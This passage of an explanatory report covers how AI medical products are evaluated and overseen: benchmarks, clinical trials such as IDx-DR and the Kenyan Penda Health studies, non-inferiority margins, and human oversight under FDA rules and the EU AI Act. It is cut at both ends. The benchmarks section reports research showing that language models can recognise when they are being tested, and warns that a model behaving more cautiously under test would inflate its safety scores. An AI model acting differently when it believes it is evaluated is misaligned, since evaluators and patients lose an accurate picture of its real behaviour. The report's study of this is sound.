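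Innolitics has long argued for this, and as a consultancy that builds such systems it would benefit. Its practical case is sound. Physicians could mark 1,000 reports to train an automated marker, which could then mark thousands more and run again whenever the product changed. But the marker and the product could share a mistake, for example because both learned an outdated guideline from the same websites.

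An automated marker's errors can also distort the result. Suppose a product gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 contain a serious error. The marker catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 good answers, or 198. Physicians who reviewed only the 278 flagged answers would clear the false alarms and report 80 serious errors, a rate of 0.8% instead of 1%. To find out that the marker had missed some errors, they would also have to read a random sample of the answers it passed. A sample of 1,000 would contain about two of the 20 missed errors.

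### How Microsoft and Google tested their systems

Microsoft's claim to be on a path to medical superintelligence rested on MAI-DxO, a program that directs a language model to play a panel of physicians with different roles. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each turned into a step-by-step exercise. Each system or physician tested saw a short summary, then asked questions and ordered tests. A second language model had the full case and revealed only what was requested. Each visit and test had a price, so the researchers could compare cost as well as accuracy.

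This is a better test than a multiple-choice examination because the examinee has to decide what to find out. Using OpenAI's o3, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly at about $2,400 each. The comparison group of 21 American and British physicians averaged 20% at about $3,000. Microsoft's best-known figure, 85.5%, comes from a set-up of MAI-DxO that cost about $7,200 per case, more than twice as much as the physicians. The o3 model alone scored about 79% and cost more than either MAI-DxO set-up, so the program around it mainly saved money.

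The physicians could not consult colleagues, and the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources. The physicians were also generalists, working on cases that would usually go to specialists. The fourfold difference in accuracy is therefore between the system and a generalist working alone. The restrictions make sense for measuring what a doctor knows unaided, but a comparison made under them cannot show that the system outperforms ordinary care.

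Every case also involved a real and usually rare disease. Since the test included no healthy people, it could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a serious illness in someone with a passing virus, a risk family doctors face every day. The test covered knowledge and information gathering well, but not whether the software stays within scope, how it treats different groups or how patients understand it.

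Google tested a different set of skills with AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025), actors playing patients in 159 scenarios held separate text conversations with AMIE and with one of 20 primary care physicians, without knowing which was which. The actors and a group of specialists then rated the consultations. AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than the physicians and scored higher on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures and 25 of the actors' 26.

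The design is strong because the actors and specialists did not know whether they were judging AMIE or a physician, and they rated communication as well as diagnosis. But text chat suited AMIE better than the physicians, who seldom consult that way and could not see, hear or examine the actors. A physician typing brief replies under time pressure may seem cold next to a system that easily writes long, considerate ones. The result supports a claim about text consultations with actors following a script, who usually give clearer answers than sick people do.

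A later AMIE study, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu et al., 2025), moved from diagnosis to treatment. It compared the system with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios that each covered several visits. Specialists judged AMIE's management plans to be at least as good as the physicians' overall, and more precise about treatments and tests. In a separate exam on medicines, both the system and the physicians did better when they could look up drug information, which is a reason to let physicians use their references in any comparison that claims to represent normal practice.

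These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so current systems would probably score higher, but higher scores would not fix the flaws in the comparisons. Whether a system passes can also depend on which clinicians it is compared with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked whether a product's performance should match "a panel of qualified clinicians" or "a median clinician in practice".

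Suppose a specialist panel agrees on the right plan for 100 patients, and a product reaches the same plan for 88 of them. The median physician matches the panel for 84 patients when working alone, and for 91 with normal references and a colleague to ask. The product therefore does better than the physician working alone but worse than the one with normal support, and it would fail if the FDA required it to match the panel 95 times. Where no physician is available, the fair comparison may be with delayed care or no care. WSGR reports that the FDA is asking about that comparison, and about whether testers should sometimes measure the clinician and the software as a team. If a product's output always goes to a clinician, the team's result is the one that affects patients.

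### From tested cases to untested ones

A test on a few thousand cases is useful only if its results predict how the system will perform on the millions of cases outside the test. The FDA identifies three weaknesses in public benchmarks: contamination, saturation and cases that do not represent real patients.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data, which may include much of the public internet, contains the test questions. Suppose a model can solve 70% of new cases and has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions on a test. It will score 100% on the memorised questions and 70% on the rest, or 79% overall. Nori and colleagues tried to limit this problem by setting aside the 56 most recent cases, many of which appeared after the models' training ended, and found that the system still did well on them.

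A developer can get a similar advantage without any leak by adjusting its product until it does well on a known test. Aldo Badano, an FDA scientist, raised this risk of overfitting at an agency advisory meeting on generative AI, according to an FDA summary. The problem is awkward for the FDA because, as WSGR explains, the agency uses "benchmarking" to mean published and reusable tests. Innolitics welcomes the idea of a common test because reviewers could compare products directly. But companies will work harder to raise their scores, by any means, as those scores become more important.

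Medical boards keep their exam questions secret and replace them regularly. The FDA is asking whether independent organisations could hold test sets that developers would never see. This would cost money. It would also need careful security, because testing a product that runs on the developer's servers sends every question there. The organisation would need either a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions or a copy of the product to run on its own machines.

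A test is saturated when the leading products all score near the top. If one product gets 98% on a test of 500 questions and another gets 97%, the difference is five questions, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. A saturated test can still rule out a bad product, but it cannot identify the best one or show how products behave on harder cases.

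Unrepresentative cases are the hardest of the three problems to notice, because the score looks normal. Published cases tend to be rare and well documented, while patients leave things out and have several illnesses at once. The volunteers in the *Nature Medicine* experiment, who had to describe the symptoms themselves, got poor results from chatbots. Developers can create as many simulated patients as they need, including rare emergencies that a small sample would miss. But a simulated patient written by a language model may describe symptoms more clearly than a sick person would. The FDA asks how makers should account for such differences. One check is to run the product on a smaller set of real records and see whether it makes the same kinds of mistakes.

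Systems can also recognise that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Later models may well do better.

A system that recognises a test can distort the result even without any deceit. A message that begins "A 54-year-old man presents with" reads like an examination question and may prompt a careful, textbook answer, while the same man writing "chest feels weird since lunch lol" might get a casual one. If a system behaves more cautiously whenever it detects a test, its safety scores will be too high, and adding more questions of the same kind will not correct them. Testers can reduce the problem by using the wording, typing errors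 and interruptions of real conversations, and by comparing how the system behaves on test cases and on matched cases from ordinary use.

Some researchers would change what a test measures. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, propose using the methods that psychologists apply to human abilities. Testers would estimate a few underlying abilities, such as reasoning about quantities, and use them to predict performance on new tasks. A simple version of the mathematics is

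P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where P is the probability of a correct answer, a is the system's ability, d is the difficulty of the question on the same scale, and e is about 2.718. If a system's ability is 2, it should answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 88% of the time and a question of difficulty 3 only 27% of the time. Once testers know how difficult a new task is, they can estimate the system's performance without testing that task directly.

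This would be valuable for an "AI doctor" because it would give a reason to expect success on complaints beyond those tested. But it depends on the same questions being hard for people and for different models. A question that most physicians find hard, such as naming a rare genetic disease, may be easy for a language model, and the model may fail on something a student would get right. Difficulty scales built from human results could therefore be misleading, and scales built from today's models may not suit later ones. Average ability is also a poor guide to rare, catastrophic mistakes, which can come from a single unusual weakness.

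Regulators can test the method's predictions instead of accepting or rejecting it on principle. A developer could estimate its system's abilities from cases of cough and urinary pain, then give an independent tester a forecast of the system's score on 300 cases of back pain before anyone runs them. If the forecast is 88% and the system scores 87%, the regulator has some reason to trust the next forecast. If the system scores 70%, the developer will have to test it separately on back pain, and probably on every other complaint it wants to claim the system can handle.

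## Confirming performance with real patients

A system that performs as forecast on 300 new cases of back pain has only been tested on written cases. Patients who contact a telehealth service may leave out information, misread the answer or ignore it. The FDA's discussion paper therefore proposes a second stage after benchmarking, called clinical confirmation. Few developers have reached this stage. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) gathered 557 studies of medical AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert reviews.

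### Five kinds of confirmation

The FDA lists five approaches to confirming performance, in rising order of rigour. It would match the approach to the product's risk. Innolitics quotes the agency as saying that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case".

| Approach | What it measures | Who bears the risk | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Output on stored records of real patients | No patient, apart from privacy | Anything the original clinician did not ask or record |
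| Shadow deployment | Output on current patients, hidden from the people treating them | No patient, while the output stays hidden | How patients and clinicians respond to the output |
| Standardised patients | Whole consultations with trained actors | Nobody who is ill | The confusion and omissions of sick people |
| Clinician adjudication | Experts' judgement of the output in real cases | Patients, if the output has already influenced their care | Mistakes the experts share, and harm that appears later |
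| Prospective study | Accuracy or health in patients enrolled under a plan written in advance | The enrolled patients | Rare or slow harms, and other kinds of clinic |

Retrospective evaluation is quick because the records already exist, and the FDA would let developers add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce. But if the doctor never asked whether a headache began suddenly, a product that would have asked can't get the answer from the record.

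A product can also perform better on stored data than with real patients. IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye disease in photographs, found 97% of cases in a laboratory collection. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that an almost identical version found 87% in ordinary clinics. In the laboratory, the experts who set the correct answers used only the photographs given to the program. In the trial, they had better photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, while the program was given pictures taken by novices.

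Shadow deployment suits software that reads scans, because the scan is the same whether or not anyone sees the software's report. It suits a chatbot much less well, because a patient's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply, which the patient never sees in shadow mode. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow results would be enough to support a review, and the agency could start by treating software that reads scans separately from chatbots. Researchers also need a rule for what to do when the hidden output flags a bleed that the clinicians have missed.

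Trained actors can test a whole conversation safely, as they did in Google's early experiments with AMIE, but they usually describe symptoms more clearly than sick people do. The Oxford experiment in *Nature Medicine* instead randomly assigned untrained volunteers to use either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the written scenarios directly. Volunteers who used the same chatbots did so only about a third of the time, no better than the control group. Some left out important details, and some did not pick the right answer from the chatbot's suggestions. A test with trained actors could have missed most of this problem.

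Clinicians can judge a model's advice on real cases. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and are not physicians. In 2024 they could press a button to have OpenAI's GPT-4o comment on their notes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. They judged that 99% of the advice followed local guidelines, but that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. In one error, the model read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

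The clinical officers adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations in full or in part. The advice reduced or removed a risk in 118 consultations, only about a fifth of those where the original notes contained one. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm. But the physicians could judge only what the notes contained, so they would probably have missed a stiff neck that a clinical officer had overlooked.

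A prospective study can be small and have no comparison group. In 2025 AMIE took medical histories from patients who had booked urgent appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, while physicians watched each conversation. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, none of the 98 conversations in the analysis needed a safety stop, although the researchers found one hallucination and clarified clinical points in five cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study covered one hospital and that Google's parent company funded it.

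None of the 98 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients also had an appointment with a doctor, so the study supports a claim about AMIE taking histories under supervision. It cannot show what would happen to patients who had only AMIE.

### One disease, one camera

In 2018 IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that is a leading cause of blindness in working-age Americans. The trial behind the authorisation is still a useful benchmark for proving that an AI system can work autonomously.

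Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took a second, more detailed set, and specialists at a reading centre graded these without seeing the program's output. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the trial ended.

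The researchers could analyse 819 participants. The program detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, for a sensitivity (the share of sick people a test detects) of about 87%. It detected all 16 people who had the most advanced form. Its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) was about 91% after correcting for the deliberate recruitment of people at higher risk.

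Abràmoff and colleagues report that sensitivity and specificity exceeded the goals of 85% and 82.5%, respectively. The sensitivity estimate was above 85%, but its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, extended down to 81.8%. The formal test ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, as it was designed to. A hospital could therefore be confident that the program's sensitivity was well above 75%, but not that it was above 85%.

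The FDA authorised a narrow claim. Its order covers adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and names the one camera that clinics may use. The agency warns in its decision summary that the program "is only designed to detect diabetic retinopathy". In the trial, the experts noticed enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 participants, and the program flagged only five of them. When the maker later paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new prospective study at eight clinics (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*).

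The trial also did not measure whether patients' sight improved. It did not need to, because previous research had established that finding retinopathy early prevents blindness. For many of the conditions an "AI doctor" might diagnose, nobody has shown that earlier detection helps.

### The same method for hundreds of conditions

The IDx-DR trial needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. A group of 900 participants was enough because nearly a quarter had the disease. The table applies the same requirement to rarer conditions, using an invented price of $1,000 per patient for a thorough expert examination.

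| Share of patients with the condition | Patients to examine | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 4 (IDx-DR) | 900 | $0.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | 14,900 | $15 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 149,000 | $149 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,490,000 | $1.5 billion |

One large group of patients, rather than 300 separate groups, could be used to test a claim covering 300 conditions. But the rarest condition would determine how large the group had to be, and no single examination can check a person for 300 diseases. Passing every test would also be hard. A good product with an 85% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only about a 20% chance of passing all ten.

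Lenz considers the FDA's five approaches reasonable and familiar from other devices, and expects sample size and statistics to be the difficult part. The FDA concedes that these studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", meaning they may be too small to detect the effects that device trials usually measure.

Developers can study fewer patients by recruiting from specialist clinics, where rare diseases are more common. But those patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to recognise. A better option is to group conditions by the decision they require. If one patient in 50 needs a same-day examination for any reason, a study of about 7,500 patients will include 149 who need one. The study would support a claim that the product sends the right people to be examined, but not that it can diagnose them.

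Grouping conditions together can hide a product's failure on a dangerous one. If only three of the 149 patients are having heart attacks, a product that misses all three can still score 98%. The developer would therefore also have to test the product on a large set of stored cases for each of the most dangerous conditions.

### Measuring patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few large randomised trials of a language model to measure patient outcomes. The trial ran in Penda's clinics in 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool, which checked their notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Physicians who did not know which patients had been in the AI group decided whether each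 reported problem counted as a treatment failure within 14 days. Failures ranged from returning with the same symptoms to a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit.

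The adjustment can reverse the direction of the effect because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 to the AI group and 585 to the control group. If the first clinic's patients were sicker, the raw figures would make the AI look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is fairer, but it depends on a statistical model, which is a reason to be cautious about a small effect.

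Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinical officer had used the AI. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors did not clearly lead to better health, perhaps because many patients in primary care recover whatever the diagnosis or treatment plan.

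This is weak evidence that such tools are useless. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The clinical officers were free to ignore the advice, Penda already audited its care closely, and GPT-4o is far behind current models. The tool cost only about four cents per patient, and the clinics spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. But a developer should not claim that its tool improves patients' health if it can show only that the tool improves clinical notes.

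### Better than whom?

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 patients contact the telehealth service, and 50 of them need a same-day examination. Working alone, the software misses six of the 50.

| Comparator | Missed, out of 50 | Verdict on the software alone |
|---|---|---|
| No care: patients decide for themselves | 30 | Better |
| Average clinician | 8 | Better |
| Clinician using the software | 4 | Worse |
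| Expert panel | 2 | Worse |

All four verdicts are correct, so a company could choose the most flattering one without misstating a number. The right comparator depends on what care patients would otherwise get. A service that plans to replace its clinicians should compare the software with those clinicians, but also consider the third row, because it could instead keep the clinicians and give them the software. The expert panel is a good standard for deciding which answers are correct, but few patients have access to one.

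Similar reversals occur in real studies. In an older trial with 50 physicians, described in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?*, ChatGPT alone scored more than 92% on written cases. Physicians scored 73.7% with their usual references and 76.3% when they could also use ChatGPT, which was not a significant difference. Newer models and better training might change that, but a hospital that bought the software for its doctors because of the 92% score would have gained less than it expected.

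Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, tested a chatbot that used dialysis patients' own clinical data. After four weeks, patients who used it reported less need for information about medicines and diet than patients who used a general chatbot (2.93 versus 3.86 on a five-point scale). The difference between the personalized chatbot and standard care was not statistically significant. Only 42 patients completed the study, 14 in each group, which was too few to establish whether the chatbot was better than standard care.

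A waiting list is an easier comparator than a therapist. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial in which users of a therapy chatbot improved more than people waiting for access. That is useful evidence for someone who would otherwise get no help, but it does not show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist. People who know they are still waiting may also report less improvement for that reason alone.

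How good IDx-DR looks also depends on what it is compared with. It missed 13% of the disease identified by the reading centre, whose grading defined the correct answer. But in earlier studies, eye doctors who examined patients directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease, measured against the same grading standard. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough.

### Subgroups and rare harms

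A product can work well on average but badly for one group of patients. In the Kenyan trial, the researchers found no sign that the AI's effect varied with age, but only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis were over 55. At a failure rate of 2%, that group would have about three treatment failures, far too few to compare. A regulator should treat that result as an absence of evidence about older patients, who account for much of an American family doctor's work.

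Missing results can affect some groups more than others. In the IDx-DR trial, the researchers could not analyse results for 73 participants because the program rejected their photographs or the experts' grading was incomplete. Black participants made up 47% of these 73 people, but only 28% of those whose results could be analysed. The paper reports no significant difference by race between the two groups, but a simple comparison of the percentages suggests the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A product that is equally accurate for everyone it assesses can still serve one group worse if it fails to give that group an answer more often.

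Researchers who examine many subgroups or outcomes will also find differences due to chance. Twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold produce one false alarm on average. In Kenya, clinical officers with the AI identified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes than those without it. The researchers suggest that the AI had recognised some of these patients as already diabetic, but they had not corrected for the number of comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance. A developer can guard against both problems by naming a few important subgroups in advance and recruiting enough people in each.

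Rare harms are harder to study because recruiting enough extra patients quickly becomes too expensive. In the main comparison, 14 deaths or hospital admissions occurred in the AI group and 17 in the control group. The confidence interval for the odds ran from 70% lower with AI to 94% higher. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in such events took more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. Even a trial that large would miss a delayed cancer diagnosis if it followed patients for only 14 days.

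### Fixing the margin in advance

Software that costs less or is available at midnight may be worth using even if it is no more accurate than a clinician. Its maker can run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a product is worse than the comparator by more than a stated amount. That amount, called the margin, is the largest loss of performance that would be acceptable in return for the other benefits. If d is the software's miss rate minus the clinicians' miss rate, and M is the margin, the software passes when

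upper confidence limit of d < M

Suppose a trial includes 400 urgent patients in each group. The clinicians miss 16 (4%) and the software misses 20 (5%). The difference is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to 3.9, so the data are compatible with software that misses nearly twice as many urgent patients as clinicians do. The lack of a statistically significant difference therefore doesn't show that the software is as good as a clinician, though the company might announce that it does.

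Because the upper limit is 3.9 points, the software fails with a margin of two points but passes with a margin of four. Anyone who chooses the margin after seeing that limit can therefore choose the verdict, so the developer and the regulator have to agree on the margin before the trial starts. They should base it on how much a missed case harms a patient.

Stricter margins require larger trials. If the clinicians and the software both really miss 4% of urgent patients, a trial with a one-point margin needs about 6,000 urgent patients in each group to have an 80% chance of passing the software. If one patient in 50 is urgent, each group needs about 300,000 patients in total. A two-point margin reduces that to about 75,000, but the trial could then pass software that misses 50% more urgent patients than the clinicians do.

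The Kenyan trial had no preset margin. Its estimate ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. That range would have met a margin of two extra failures per 1,000, but not one of half a failure. The paper's abstract calls the AI assistance "safe", but its discussion warns against treating the lack of observed differences as proof of equal safety. The warning is the better reading, especially for deaths and hospital admissions, where the uncertainty was much greater.

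Carelessness in running a non-inferiority trial can help a product pass it. In Kenya, a configuration error temporarily gave some clinical officers in a trial's control group access to the AI. Errors like this make the two groups more alike, which can hide a harm in a non-inferiority trial, just as it can hide a benefit in a trial looking for one. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that each group received the care the trial plan assigned to it.

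Standards can also slip from one product to the next. Suppose clinicians miss 4% of urgent cases, and each new product is allowed to miss up to one percentage point more than the one before it. The fifth product could miss 9%, even though every product had passed its own trial. Makers can prevent this by comparing each new product with clinicians instead of with its predecessor.

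## What human supervisors must be able to do

Even after a product passes its trial, clinicians will usually supervise its use at first. This protects patients only if the clinicians notice the product's mistakes while they can still act on them.

### Four forms of supervision

| Form | What happens | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A clinician must approve each AI decision before it takes effect | Patients wait, and a hurried clinician may approve everything |
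| Full retrospective review | A clinician checks every decision after it takes effect | The patient may already have taken the wrong drug |
| Sampled review | A clinician checks some of the decisions after they take effect | Nobody looks at most of the errors |
| Escalation | The system hands a case to a clinician when it reaches its limits | A system that is confidently wrong hands nothing over |

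Some clinicians already work under similar supervision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that in some settings a physician must co-sign a nurse practitioner's prescriptions, while in others nurse practitioners work without any physician. The paper also describes AI services with comparable arrangements. K Health's chatbot interviews patients, but a physician must review any prescription before it goes out. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner rates each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. ASHABot, which advises community health workers in India, sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on the answer.

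A clinician can also watch the AI's conversations live, as physicians did when Google's AMIE took histories at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the supervising physician had to interrupt if anyone seemed at immediate risk of harm, if the conversation badly distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Live supervision is a sensible precaution in a first study, but it doesn't save physicians any time.

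### What each form needs

Most obviously, supervisors need enough time. In a simulation by Vedadi and colleagues, physicians who reviewed AMIE's work needed about 40% less time than a full text consultation takes. At that rate, a review would take 12 minutes instead of the 20 needed for a consultation, and a physician could handle five patients an hour instead of three. But a service that allows only two minutes per case cannot expect the same quality of review.

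Supervisors must also be competent in the field and see the evidence behind a decision as well as the AI's summary of it. In one simulated case, AMIE's note omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A physician who read only the note would have had no reason to disagree. Even a full transcript contains only the answers to questions the system asked. AMIE covered more of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case than the human clinicians did, but still only 64%. Supervisors therefore need a way to question the patient themselves, and some physicians in the simulation complained that they had too little opportunity to do so.

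A supervisor needs the authority to overrule the system without a manager's permission, and a way to stop it altogether. If a supervisor finds the system recommending a drug that the manufacturer has withdrawn, rejecting one prescription doesn't protect the other patients. Escalation depends on someone being available, so a service that runs all night needs a clinician on duty all night.

Prior approval also requires that nothing important reach the patient before the clinician approves it. A chatbot that mentions cancer during the interview, for example, has given its diagnosis before the clinician can review it. To prevent this, Vedadi and colleagues had a second AI agent check each reply for individual medical advice. Raters found no such advice in 90% of AMIE's conversations, and no definite advice in the other 10%.

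### The American test: can a clinician review the basis?

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions of the 2016 exemption from American device rules for some clinical software. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

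The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they developed and validated it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack can be exempt from device rules, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours cannot.

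The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version in one important way. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The telehealth company's software might therefore avoid device regulation when it suggests an antibiotic to a physician. It could not avoid regulation when sending self-care advice to a patient, because software that makes recommendations to patients is a device.

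Lawyers have criticised the guidance as vague and thinly supported. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency cites only one article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The citation is weak, but newer medical experiments support the concern.

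A more serious problem is that busy clinicians may not review the basis of a recommendation even when they can. The basis the software displays may also be misleading. Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?* that many AI explanations are approximations produced after the prediction, which can increase clinicians' trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### The European test: can a person oversee the system?

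European law requires human oversight. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, involving a human does not remove a system's high-risk status, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports.

The AI Act's rule for makers, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, will apply to AI medical devices from August 2028. It requires makers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its abilities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. These people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

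The organisation that uses the system has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that following its instructions for use may present a risk, and it must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

These two articles cover most of what a supervisor needs, but neither mentions time. A hospital could argue that one physician checking 300 cases a day has the "necessary support", and a regulator would have no numerical limit to cite in response. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls the lack of clear standards for "effective" oversight an unsolved problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on makers and gives too little attention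 to how design and working conditions cause the bias.

### Overseeing a chain of actions

Reviewing an answer is harder when a system has taken dozens of steps to reach it and has acted along the way. Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, argues that the supervisor has to govern a workflow and may never see most of the steps. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 82% of the time. Early errors can also be hard to spot later. For example, an agent that misreads a kidney test may then use the wrong result to calculate a drug dose, with no error in the calculation itself.

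Critics can fairly object that Article 14 suits a single output better than a chain of actions, because a person can easily override a sentence on a screen but can't reverse an injection. However, the article also requires that people can monitor the system while it runs and stop it. The Commission's draft guidelines treat agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose as one system, so a maker can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts.

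But stopping an agent can itself cause harm. If an agent is replacing a patient's blood thinner with another, and a physician stops it after it cancels the old prescription but before it orders the new one, the patient is left with neither. Article 14 requires the system to halt "in a safe state", so the maker would have to ensure that stopping the agent at that point restores the old prescription.

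The records may not show whether anyone could have intervened. A log might show that an agent ordered a drug at 14:02, but not who had the authority to prevent the order or how long they had to do so. Janssen argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) that such a log cannot prove that a human was able to intervene, even if nobody has tampered with it. This is a logical argument, and Janssen has not yet published results from a planned experiment with expert panels. The argument is convincing on this point because even experts cannot recover a fact that the log does not contain.

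*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and the agent's action. A hospital could use this distinction to require human approval between the decision and the action whenever the action is hard to undo. Article 14 allows this arrangement but doesn't specify at which stage a person must intervene, so technical standards will have to.

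### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Sánchez reviews several experiments that measured automation bias directly. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real products are wrong far less often than this one was, so the experiment shows that experts are susceptible but not how often they would be misled in practice.

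An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is worrying wherever clinicians are supposed to catch what the AI misses.

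Training may not solve the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Those given AI advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but the result suggests that the awareness required by Article 14 is not enough protection alone.

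The best evidence from real care is mixed. The Kenyan clinical officers followed more than half of GPT-4o's harmful recommendations, at least in part. But in a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' referrals to specialists, an analysis could not distinguish between the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's reports and those of physicians who had not. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* interprets this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. However, the physicians might have ignored the reports altogether, and the analysis did not examine what happened when a report was wrong.

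People tend to defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist can look again at a spot the software has marked, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. One remedy is for supervisors to record their own opinion before they see the AI's, which protects their independence but uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

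### Loss of skill

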